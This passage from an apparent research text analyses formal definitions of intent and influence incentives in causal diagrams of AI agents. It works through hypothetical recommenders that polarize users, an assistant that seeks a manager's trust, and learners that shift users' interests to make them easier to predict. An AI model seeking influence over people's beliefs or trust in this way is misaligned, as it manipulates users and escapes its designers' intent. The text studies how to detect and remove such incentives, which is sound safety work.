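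A definition of intent should also allow an intended result to be unlikely. Suppose an assassin fires from far away, with a 5% chance of killing his target. The death would add 100 to his utility and firing subtracts 1, so firing has an expected utility of 4. If the target were going to die anyway in the cases where the shot would have hit, not firing would have an expected utility of 5, so he would not fire. He therefore intends the death by Ward and colleagues' definition.

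Read literally, Ashton's own definition of direct intent implies that the tactical bomber directly intends the civilian deaths. The definition requires that the agent have a choice, be able to observe or infer the result, and foresee that the action can cause it. The agent must also aim at the result, but this condition is met if some other action would have been less likely to cause it. Ashton defends this by saying that courts infer aims from actions, as when someone points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. The tactical bomber also meets the condition, since he could have stayed at base. Almost any harm that an agent foresees and could have avoided would then count as directly intended, and few would be only obliquely intended.

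Ashton expects algorithms to cause harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, so a definition that covers side effects may be more useful to a court. Such a definition also requires no information about what the system values, beyond the fact that the system intends something. If a recommender knew that its outrage posts were virtually certain to keep a user awake, it would obliquely intend the user's loss of sleep, even though that loss does not help it get clicks.

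But a definition that requires only certainty counts far too many side effects as obliquely intended. Ashton observes that the plane bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping. Anyone applying the definition to an AI system would first have to decide which side effects matter.

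## A helpful assistant that becomes trusted: influence that is welcome but not needed

In the examples so far, the agent regrets the side effect or does not care about it, but an agent can also welcome a side effect. *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, a chapter on intention in criminal law, describes foreseen side effects as things that a person expects and might want, but does not act in order to bring about. An AI system's influence can be a side effect of this kind. People come to trust a system that helps them, and their trust gives it more say in what they do, whether or not it helped them in order to gain that influence.

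Suppose an assistant program can prepare the annual accounts of a small theatre. If it does, the manager, Nadia, will trust it and start to follow its advice on spending. Finished accounts are worth $h$ to the assistant, Nadia's trust is worth $t$, and the effort subtracts $c \ge 0$. Helping is therefore worth $h + t - c$, and doing nothing is worth 0.

In the diagram, arrows lead from the decision to the accounts, the trust and the effort, and from each of these to utility. No arrow leads from the accounts to the trust. Nadia trusts the assistant because she sees it working, so either the accounts or her trust could exist without the other.

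### Influence that need not be useful

Carey defines the impact incentive to cover all the influence that an optimal agent exerts, useful or not. We choose a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure $\delta$ of the distance between two values of a variable, and a threshold $k$ above zero. There is an impact incentive on a variable $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big) > k$$

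for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables. Here $W^{\pi}(\varepsilon)$ is the value that $W$ takes in that setting under $\pi$.

The thesis restricts $W$ to variables that are not descendants of the decision, meaning that no directed path leads from the decision to them. This appears to be a misprint, because a decision cannot affect such variables and the distance would always be zero. The restriction also contradicts Carey's theorem, which states that a diagram permits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if $W$ and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision.

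The criterion requires the decision to affect utility but, unlike the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, doesn't require a path from $W$ to utility. If the decision didn't affect utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline, which leaves $W$ at its baseline value. To show that the criterion is complete, Carey builds a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and both $W$ and the utility equal the decision. The only optimal decision is 1, so $W$ differs from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

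If the baseline is doing nothing, the assistant has an impact incentive on Nadia's trust whenever helping is its only optimal decision, even if the trust isn't useful. If the baseline is instead a predecessor that did the accounts every year and earned the same trust, there is no impact incentive, because Nadia trusts the new assistant exactly as much as she would have trusted the old one.

### Five assistants

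The table gives five sets of values for $(h, t, c)$. Helping is optimal in all of them, so each assistant has an impact incentive on trust, with doing nothing as the baseline.

| Case | Helps | Helps, but no trust | Does nothing, but is trusted | Does nothing, but accounts get done | Control incentive on trust? | Intends the trust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless trust (10, 0, 4) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 | No | No |
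| Bonus trust (10, 3, 4) | 9 | 6 | 3 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Easy work (10, 3, 2) | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Small task (3, 3, 4) | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Unwelcome trust (10, −3, 4) | 3 | 6 | −3 | 10 | Yes | No |

An assistant has an instrumental control incentive over trust if removing its optimal decision's effect on trust would change that decision's value. Only an assistant that is indifferent to trust lacks this incentive, so an assistant that would rather not be trusted, perhaps because its designers penalize it for gaining influence, still has it.

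The last column shows the results of the test for intent, which checks whether doing nothing would be at least as good as helping if an outcome were guaranteed. With bonus trust, doing nothing yields 10 if the accounts are guaranteed, compared with 9 for helping, but only 3 if the trust is guaranteed. The assistant therefore intends to finish the accounts but does not intend to be trusted.

With easy work, neither outcome is enough alone, because 10 and 3 are both less than 11. Together they are worth 13, so the assistant intends both. With the small task, either outcome is enough alone, since 3 is more than 2, and the assistant again intends both.

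Under the short version of the test in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, the assistant with easy work does not intend to become trusted, because it would still do the accounts even if it were certain to be trusted, scoring 11 instead of 3.

### Adding an effect or taking it away

Carey calls the test used in the table additive intent, because it adds the effect to an alternative. A second definition, subtractive intent, takes the effect away from the policy that the agent chose. Let $\pi^*$ be that policy and $\pi'$ a worse alternative. The agent intends to influence the variables in $\mathbf{Z}$ if $\mathbf{Z}$ is a smallest set for which

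$$\text{additive:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

$$\text{subtractive:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{\mathbf{Z}_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

Subtractive intent resembles the instrumental control incentive, since both remove an effect from the agent's actual policy. The incentive requires only that this changes utility, while subtractive intent requires utility to fall at least as far as the value of the alternative. Without the bonus from trust, helping is worth 6 instead of 9, which is still better than the 0 for doing nothing. The example therefore meets the condition for the incentive but not the one for subtractive intent.

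The two kinds of intent always agree about the assistant. Helping is better than doing nothing by $h + t - c$. Guaranteeing trust raises the value of doing nothing by $t$, and taking trust away lowers the value of helping by $t$. Either change makes helping no better than doing nothing if $t \geq h + t - c$. The same reasoning applies to the accounts, where the condition is $h \geq h + t - c$, and to both outcomes together, where it is $h + t \geq h + t - c$.

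The subtractive and additive tests give the same result here because trust is worth the same to the assistant whether or not it does the accounts. By contrast, polarization was useful to the single-post recommender only when it recommended the outrage post, so its intent was subtractive but not additive.

### When trust is only a bonus

We can now work out when the assistant intends to be trusted. Suppose helping is strictly better than doing nothing. Guaranteeing trust closes the gap by itself if $t \geq h + t - c$, which simplifies to $h \leq c$. Guaranteeing the accounts closes it by itself if $t \leq c$. Guaranteeing both always closes it, because only the cost of the effort is left. The smallest sufficient sets then give four possibilities:

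| | Trust is worth no more than the effort ($t \leq c$) | Trust is worth more than the effort ($t > c$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accounts are worth more than the effort ($h > c$)** | Intends only the accounts | Intends both |
| **Accounts are worth no more than the effort ($h \leq c$)** | Intends both | Intends only the trust |

So the trust is unintended if and only if the accounts alone would justify the effort of helping and the trust alone would not outweigh that effort.

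The rule applies in the same way to the accounts and the trust. If the values were (3, 10, 4) instead of (10, 3, 4), the assistant would intend only to be trusted, and the finished accounts would be welcome but not needed. Nadia would see the same work and the same result in both cases.

The verdict changes when the work is easier, even though trust is worth 3 in both cases and the accounts alone would be reason enough to help. The two assistants would behave differently if an accountant were already going to finish the accounts. Doing them again would then gain only trust, so the assistant whose effort counts as 4 would leave them alone, while the one whose effort counts as 2 would still do them.

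### Trust that only saves effort

Additive and subtractive intent can disagree if trust is useful only to an assistant that helps. In a variant of the small task, Nadia's trust saves the assistant from answering her questions about the accounts but no longer affects her spending. The work lowers the assistant's utility by 1 if she trusts it and by 4 if she doesn't.

Helping is still worth 2 and helping without trust −1, so subtractive intent is present. But an assistant that does nothing has no questions to answer, so guaranteeing trust leaves the value of doing nothing at 0. Additive intent is therefore absent.

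This has the same structure as Kamm's party, where the host counts on her guests to feel indebted and clean up afterwards. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, contrasts it with a party given by a candidate for a country club's board, who wants the guests to feel indebted so they will vote for him. He has a use for their indebtedness apart from the party, just as the original assistant has a use for trust apart from the accounts.

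Liao doubts that this difference matters morally. Suppose someone invites a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant, knowing the friend will insist on paying, and would not have arranged the dinner otherwise. The purpose is a pleasant evening together, but Liao thinks the host is still taking advantage of the friend's wealth. Anyone who agrees has a reason to prefer subtractive intent, which counts the friend's paying as intended, over additive intent, which does not because a paid bill is worth nothing without a dinner.

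Kamm (2025) proposes a further check in *Intention and Genocide*. She imagines an attack on a military facility that would be pointless if the local people quickly rebuilt it. The attackers expect grief for civilians killed in the attack to keep the local people from rebuilding. Kamm argues that the attackers do not intend those deaths if they would do nothing extra to kill the civilians after learning that they had survived, even if killing them were easy.

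An agent that only maximizes utility will rarely pass this check. If Nadia still had questions after the assistant prepared the accounts, winning her trust would raise its utility by 3, so it would take any available step that lowered its utility by less than that. A person may refuse such a step on principle, but this assistant follows only its utility function. Liao also argues that the check is too strict a test of intention. Someone who passes a tray of nuts to an enemy with a deadly nut allergy may intend to kill him, even if they would not try again if he declined.

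### A way to help without earning trust

Now suppose the assistant can also do the accounts without putting its name on them. The work is the same, but Nadia does not know who did it, so she trusts the assistant no more than before. Unsigned help is worth $h - c$.

| Case | Signed help | Unsigned help | Best choice | Impact incentive on trust? | Intends to be trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless trust | 6 | 6 | Either | No | No |
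| Bonus trust | 9 | 6 | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Easy work | 11 | 8 | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Small task | 2 | −1 | Signed | Yes | Yes |
| Unwelcome trust | 3 | 6 | Unsigned | No | No |

Bonus trust now counts as intended, although the assistant's utility function has not changed. If the assistant were certain to be trusted anyway, unsigned help would be worth 6 + 3 = 9, the same as signed help. So, compared with unsigned help, the assistant signs its work in order to be trusted. Ward and colleagues require only one alternative in the reference set to pass this test, and unsigned help does.

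The impact incentive disappears where trust is useless or unwelcome, because the assistant can now help without gaining trust. The assistant with unwelcome trust still has an instrumental control incentive on trust, since its unsigned help would be worth 3 instead of 6 if Nadia trusted the assistant. Carey writes that an impact incentive applies to every variable with an instrumental control incentive. This is true of the incentives a diagram permits, but it can fail once we fix the baseline, as it does for this assistant.

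With more than one alternative, it also matters how a definition combines them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the agent's action with whichever alternative is best once the outcome is guaranteed. Carey counts an outcome as intended over a whole set of alternatives only if the agent intends it over each of them. If the reference set contains both doing nothing and unsigned help, the assistant intends the following:

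| Definition | Bonus trust | Easy work |
|---|---|---|
| Ward and colleagues: one alternative is enough | Accounts and trust | Accounts and trust |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: the best alternative | Accounts and trust | Only trust |
| Carey: every alternative | Neither | Only trust |

When the work is easy, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition has the same problem as with the philanthropist who seemed to support only schools. Guaranteeing trust makes unsigned help worth 11, the same as signed help, so trust is sufficient on its own, whereas guaranteeing the accounts makes the best alternative worth only 10. The assistant therefore seems not to intend to finish the accounts, although finishing them provides most of its gain.

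Carey's rule gives a stranger result for bonus trust. Compared with doing nothing, the assistant intends to finish the accounts but not to gain trust. Compared with unsigned help, which would also finish the accounts, it intends to gain trust but not to finish the accounts. It therefore intends neither outcome relative to the whole set of alternatives, although it has a clear reason to reject each one. Ward and colleagues' rule gives the most natural answer in both cases.

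### Should the alternatives matter?

In ordinary speech, reasons often depend on what we are comparing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Contrastivism* gives the example of cooking for vegetarian guests. Their diet is a reason to make vegetable lasagna instead of roast duck, but not instead of mushroom risotto.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example about intention. A man can choose between two jobs that pay the same, one that would impress his girlfriend and one that would please his parents. He values impressing her at 3, pleasing them at 2, the money at 5 and the effort of working at −1. He takes the job that impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

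Peet (2023) argues in *Contrastive Intentions* that intention is a relation between an agent, an action and an alternative. In Peet's main example, a billionaire offers Ben $3,000,000 to pump poisonous gas into a house. Ben discovers a family inside, but keeps pumping and kills them. It seems false that he intended to kill the family, but natural to describe him as intending to kill them rather than stop pumping. He did not intend to kill them rather than let them live, since he would have let them live if he could have done so while still pumping.

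On this view, the assistant with bonus trust intends to finish the accounts rather than do nothing, and to be trusted rather than help anonymously, and these intentions are consistent. But Peet's account is broader than Ward and colleagues' formal definition. By their definition, Ben does not intend the deaths even when the alternative is stopping, for the same reason that the tactical bomber does not intend them. Their definition also makes intentions depend on alternatives, but it excludes regretted side effects.

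We also have a moral reason to consider the alternatives. Walzer demands that people minimize the harm they foresee, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether they have done so depends on the options available. If Nadia's trust put the theatre at risk, we could fairly criticize the assistant for signing its work if it could have helped just as well without signing, but not if signed help were the only kind it could give.

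The objection is that an option the agent does not take should not change why it acted. Two assistants might both value the trust at 3, while only the second can leave its name off the accounts. Both sign, and the first would still have signed if it had been given that option. Yet by the formal definition, only the second intends to be trusted. Anyone could therefore clear an assistant of seeking influence by leaving some of its alternatives out of the description.

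Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner anticipate the objection that their reference sets leave room for arbitrary choices. They reply that there are principled ways to restrict the sets, but their reply does not settle whether to include an option the agent never had. Ward and colleagues describe the reference set as policies the agent could have followed instead, which would exclude such an option.

Kamm argues that if a state switches from one military strategy to another that is no more effective but destroys an ethnic group, the switch can demonstrate that it intends the destruction. The choice is evidence of the state's aim, but the aim need not depend on whether such a choice ever arises. Peet uses a similar hypothetical choice to argue that Ben is not fully committed to killing the family, since he would take the chance to spare them. We can also ask what the assistant would do if it could leave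 its name off. It would turn down this chance to help without being trusted.

### Which trust the assistant is optimized to obtain

An assistant is optimized to obtain trust if its utility function favours being trusted, all else equal. By this standard, the assistants in the bonus-trust, easy-work and small-task cases seek trust, while those in the useless-trust and unwelcome-trust cases do not.

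The impact incentive is too broad when the assistant has no use for trust, because it counts influence that comes with the only available way of helping. The impact incentive and the instrumental control incentive are both too broad when the trust is unwelcome. The test for intent gives the right answer in each case.

The trust counts as sought under both the instrumental control incentive and the full test for intent, with easy work and with the small task. The short version of the intent test, which covers one outcome at a time, is too narrow for easy work.

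Bonus trust is the hardest case. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the test for intent correctly shows that the assistant did not need the trust as a reason to help. But the test is too narrow to identify what the assistant is optimized to obtain, since the same assistant would choose signed over unsigned help. Adding unsigned help as an option corrects this. So does Kamm's Counterfactual Test, which counts an effect as intended if its absence would give the agent any reason not to act, even if the agent would still act. Without the trust, helping would be worth 3 less, which gives the assistant some reason not to help.

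For this model, as for the two bombers, the simplest measure is an instrumental control incentive that also records whether removing the effect raises or lowers utility. It classifies all five assistants correctly without the unsigned option. But the measure would also count trust worth only 0.01 as sought, so the size of the change matters as well as its direction. With bonus trust, the assistant would give up as much as 3 in utility to have its name on the accounts. If trust were worth 0.01, it would leave its name off if signing took almost any extra effort.

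## One learning agent drawn in two ways: how the verdict depends on the diagram

Suppose the single-post recommender learns how many clicks to expect from each post using Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the reward for each action in each situation. After every session, the program moves its estimate for the post it showed part of the way towards the number of clicks that post got. For an unpolarized user, the estimates settle at 6 clicks for the calm post and 7 for the outrage post, so the program shows the outrage post.

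Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example of this kind, in which the same learner fits two diagrams. We can treat the whole recommender as an agent that maximizes clicks. Or we can treat the agent as just the selector, the part of the program that picks the post with the highest estimate. The selector's utility is the estimate itself.

| | Whole recommender | Selector |
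|---|---|---|
| Utility | Clicks | Estimated clicks |
| Outrage post | 7 | 7 |
| Outrage post, but the user's opinion doesn't change | 4 | 7 |
| Instrumental control incentive on his later opinion? | Yes | No |
| Impact incentive on it, compared with the calm post? | Yes | Yes |

For the selector, polarizing the user is a side effect, because no path leads from his later opinion to the estimate. But the program, the posts and the user are the same in both columns. Carey warns that influence of this kind may still be finely tuned to the objective. Here, the estimate is 7 instead of 4 only because earlier users became polarized and then clicked more.

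Some disagreements between diagrams are about facts, and an experiment can settle them. In another of Carey's examples, an agent sets $D$ to 0 or 1 and a variable $W$ copies it. Utility is $W + D$ in the first diagram and $2D$ in the second, which has no arrow from $W$. Both give a utility of 2 when the agent chooses 1, but only the first has an instrumental control incentive on $W$. We can find out which diagram is correct by holding $W$ at 0 while the agent chooses 1, because utility is then 1 in the first and 2 in the second.

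This doesn't work for the recommender. Both diagrams imply that if someone undid the polarization right after the post, the clicks would fall to 4 and the estimate would stay at 7. The diagrams differ only in which number is labeled as the agent's utility.

### Leaving out a variable

The verdict can also change when we leave a variable out of the diagram. For example, the assistant with easy work intends both to finish the theatre's accounts (worth 10, less 2 for the effort) and to gain Nadia's trust (worth 3). Its diagram has a separate node for the accounts.

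If we remove the accounts node and draw an arrow straight from the decision to utility, worth 10 − 2 = 8, helping is still worth 8 + 3 = 11. But trust is now the only outcome we can guarantee apart from utility itself, and doing nothing while being trusted is worth only 3, so the assistant no longer intends to be trusted. The instrumental control incentive remains, because removing the trust lowers the value of helping from 11 to 8 in both diagrams.

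Splitting a node can have the opposite effect. With bonus trust, where the effort subtracts 4 and helping is worth 9, the assistant intends only to finish the accounts. Suppose we divide the accounts into a payroll worth 7 and a tax return worth 3, either of which someone else could do. The payroll and the trust together are worth 10, more than the 9 from helping, and neither is enough alone. The assistant now intends to be trusted, although we have only described its work in more detail.

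Some rules for drawing diagrams help with this case but do not settle it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, advise modellers to choose variables that matter to the question and that they know how to measure and change. The accounts meet this standard, but so do the payroll and the tax return. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes a more formal rule, under which a diagram must include every effect that two of its variables share. For example, if drinking orange juice while taking a medicine makes people ill, the value of each depends on the other, so a diagram that includes both must also include the illness. The accounts are an effect of the assistant's decision but not of Nadia's trust, so this rule doesn't require a node for them.

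### A lock with two digits

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentive at one can depend on what it does at the others. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens if the agent enters 9 and then 9 again, and opening it is worth 1. If the agent has entered 9, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, since any digit but 9 would lower its utility from 1 to 0. It has no such incentive if it has entered 8, because the lock then stays shut whatever it does next.

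Carey therefore defines four versions of a multi-decision incentive, which differ in the policies we have to check. In the table, we apply them to this lock and to a second lock that also opens if the agent swipes a card instead of entering the first digit.

| The second digit carries an incentive under... | Code only | Code or card |
|---|---|---|
| every policy | No | No |
| every optimal policy | Yes | No |
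| at least one optimal policy | Yes | Yes |
| at least one policy, optimal or not | Yes | Yes |

Swiping the card works as well as entering the code and makes the second digit irrelevant. An incentive that meets the condition in one row also meets the conditions in the rows below it. The versions about optimal policies suit a fully trained system, while the others also cover a system that still makes mistakes. To rule out all four from the diagram, we treat all decisions but one as chance nodes and check that no path runs from the remaining decision through the variable to utility.

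### Finding the agent by experiment

Kenton and colleagues try to base the diagram on evidence. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their method pairs each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. The agent can adapt its policy to a change in a mechanism, which applies on every occasion, but not to a one-off change in an ordinary variable.

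The example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and if it chooses left, 30%. These chances swap if we put the cheese on the left 90% of the time instead, or if we make the ice more slippery so the mouse slips 75% of the time. A mouse that learns about either change will start choosing left.

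The discovery procedure has two stages:

1. Change each variable and mechanism while holding all the others fixed, and draw an arrow to whatever responds.
2. Repeat the tests on the mechanisms after cutting some of the links between ordinary variables, to see which responses remain.

If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position is only a means. The mouse still adapts to changes in what gets it the cheese, so getting the cheese is its utility. If its choice no longer affects anything, the mouse stops adapting altogether, which identifies the choice as a decision. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to each change and that the experimenter can give each variable any relationship to its causes.

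In response to a similar objection from Christiano, they apply the procedure to an actor-critic system, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. The procedure finds two agents, an actor that maximizes the estimate and a critic that tries to make it accurate.

The recommender's selector and its estimates work similarly. Suppose polarized users no longer clicked more than other people. The estimate for the outrage post would fall from 7 to 4, and the selector would switch to the calm post. If we held the estimates fixed, the selector would keep choosing the outrage post. But if we left the estimates out of the diagram, we would see only that the choice of post adapts to how opinions affect clicks. The procedure would then find a single agent that maximizes clicks, with an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

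Kenton and colleagues accept both the detailed and the simplified diagrams of the actor-critic system. They point out that the single-agent definition of the incentive does not apply to the two-agent diagram, which needs a definition that covers the agents' joint influence. So the selector's lack of an incentive does not show that the whole recommender lacks one.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) notes that Kenton and colleagues gave no argument for the simplified diagram, and supplies one using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. On its account, several agents form a collective agent if we can predict what they do by treating them as one agent that rationally pursues a goal. This favours the diagram of the whole recommender, because that diagram predicts how the choice of post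 would change if polarization stopped producing clicks.

Including mechanisms in the diagram also reveals an ambiguity in the proposal to reward a recommender for predicted clicks. If designers fit the prediction model to past users, a change in how posts affect opinions will change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. If they remove that effect from the predictions, the change will alter neither. The ordinary diagram looks the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust an incentive analysis based on an ordinary diagram only when no mechanism other than a policy responds to another mechanism. The selector's diagram fails this condition because the estimates depend on how earlier users reacted.

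### What the experiment takes for granted

Carey considers this procedure progress but notes that its results still depend on which variables we treat as mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) likewise object that researchers have to label the mechanisms by hand.

The results also depend on which variables we include. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, and the utility if we leave out the readings. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable. The designer seeks to influence the thermometer whether or not the diagram includes the readings, but the thermometer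 is a means when they are included and an end when they are left out.

The verdict also depends on whether the diagram includes the process that created the system. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once the recommender stops learning, it will keep showing the outrage post even if polarized users no longer click more. Without its training process in the diagram, it would fail the test for agency, although training selected the post because it polarizes people.

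Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no measurement of agency can avoid such choices. An observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The boundary of a neural-network learning program, for example, could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system. It proposes examining how a system processes information, and reserves agency for the highest of three levels of processing.

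### Are goals in the system or in the model?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, extend this doubt to goals. They mainly question MacDermott and colleagues' measure of how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. On this measure, a mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69.

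Rajcic and Søgaard object that we can always describe a goal more finely. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its moves in the maze may fit all three. They add that two mice competing for the cheese have to reason about each other, which quickly makes the calculation intractable. Looking inside a system may not help either. When Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, classifiers given the networks' weights could not identify which task each had learned. They conclude that such measures describe the fit between a system and a model of it, and recommend studying behaviour in simulations with many agents.

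The objection about fine descriptions is the strongest of these, and it resembles the problem of closeness in the ethics of double effect. Experiments can partly answer it, for example by offering the mouse other food or feeding it first, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. The network experiment is weaker evidence, because different weights can produce the same behaviour, and a goal may be easier to detect in a network's activity than in its weights. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state their assumptions.

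Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, cite this critique and combine both kinds of evidence. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to navigate a grid to a goal square. They could decode a rough map of its position and the goal's from its internal activity, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. In one test, the model needed a key to open a door and always collected it. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves took it towards the key.

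A diagram of the task without the door would contain no incentive to collect the key, so the diagram alone would not have predicted this behaviour. The internal evidence lets us judge a move by where the model represents the goal, as well as by where the goal is. But Arghal and colleagues had to choose which goal and which internal map to look for, so their method still depends on a frame.

The boundary is especially hard to draw around agents built from language models. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes treating the model, its surrounding software, its environment and the user who gives it authority together as the unit of analysis. Changing the commands available to such an agent can change what it achieves, even when the model's weights stay the same.

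The same can be true of its incentives. Suppose a language model runs the recommender with sessions on Monday and Tuesday, and its software no longer shows it whether the user is polarized on Tuesday. Outrage posts on both days would average 4 + 8 = 12 clicks, the same as two calm posts. Polarizing the user on Monday would no longer give the recommender an advantage, so the instrumental control incentive on his opinion would disappear, even though the model had not changed.

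## Training a recommender to ignore its own influence: what happens when the incentive is removed

If an instrumental control incentive predicts what a capable agent will seek, removing the incentive should change what the agent does after training. Designers can remove the incentive with a path-specific objective, which gives the agent no credit for effects that pass through a chosen variable. In a simple case, they reward a recommender for the clicks predicted from a user's original opinions.

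*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* calls a variable delicate if it is hard to say what value it should have and easy for an agent to do harm by influencing it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. The market price of an asset may be another, since the law can forbid traders from moving it on purpose.

### An objective that leaves out one path

Designers first choose a default action $\bar{a}$ and work out the value $Z_{\bar{a}}$ that the delicate variable $Z$ would have had after it. They then train the agent to maximize

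$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{Z_{\bar{a}}}].$$

This is the nested counterfactual from the definition of the instrumental control incentive, now used in place of the agent's real utility.

In the single-post recommender, the outrage post gets 4 clicks from an unpolarized user and 7 from a polarized one, while the calm post always gets 6. If the calm post is the default, the calculation leaves the user's opinion unchanged, so the outrage post scores 4 and the recommender shows the calm one. If the outrage post is the default, the calculation treats him as polarized whichever post he sees, so the outrage post scores 7 and the recommender shows it, which polarizes him. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on his opinion in either case, because his real opinion never affects the score. Designers therefore need to choose a sensible default as well as remove the path from the recommendation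 through his opinion to the score.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to choose the value of the delicate variable. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a policy the designers trust. Otherwise, they can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold it at its present value. The value must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, or the incentive will return. When the effects extend over several steps, experiments alone cannot measure them, so designers must use a simulation or an approximation.

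In a small example, the resulting agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can get past only by barging them into a river. The last column of the table shows what each agent would earn if barging also subtracted 11.

| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with a penalty for barging |
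|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |

The path-specific agent avoids barging without being told that barging is bad. It can still respond to the person's position. In another version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

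The designers gave up nine-tenths of the reward here because nearly all of it depended on influencing the person. The example also assumes that the agent finds the best policy. Real learners may miss an incentive, or find one that their designers thought they had hidden.

### Incentives that a learner never finds

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can change the data they will later receive. They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn that behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

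One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns an agent ½ more in the current round but 1 less in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents only on the current round's reward, and so wanted them to defect. Cooperation would show that an agent was giving up immediate reward to improve its own future situation.

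Simple learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent copying, the agents often cooperated. Each learner still maximized only its current reward, but the copying favoured those whose earlier choices had put them in a good position.

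Copying could have this effect even when it was based on learners' results from a single round. The researchers attribute this to a correlation between rounds: an agent cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, so it is more likely to be receiving the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a Q-learner. Because it usually repeats its last action, it mostly gets a reward of 0 when it cooperates and −½ when it defects. Q-learning failed the test in 10 of 30 runs without any copying, though only when the researchers gave it a particular starting history.

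They then tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited the next learner to arrive. This reduced cooperation nearly to the level of the simple learners, but small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Their second experiment simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A neural network predicts which article a user will choose and decides what to put at the top. When a user sees an article, users of that type become more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see come back more often. The network can therefore improve its accuracy by learning what users like or by making their choices easier to predict.

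Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 networks in each and matching the random starting conditions. With the copying that this training involves, the networks became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. At equal accuracy, copying produced the larger change only once the networks were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker recommenders could not exploit the incentive. Rotating the networks did not help here. The simulation assumes that articles change people's interests, so it cannot show how much real recommenders change them, but it does show that the training method can increase the change.

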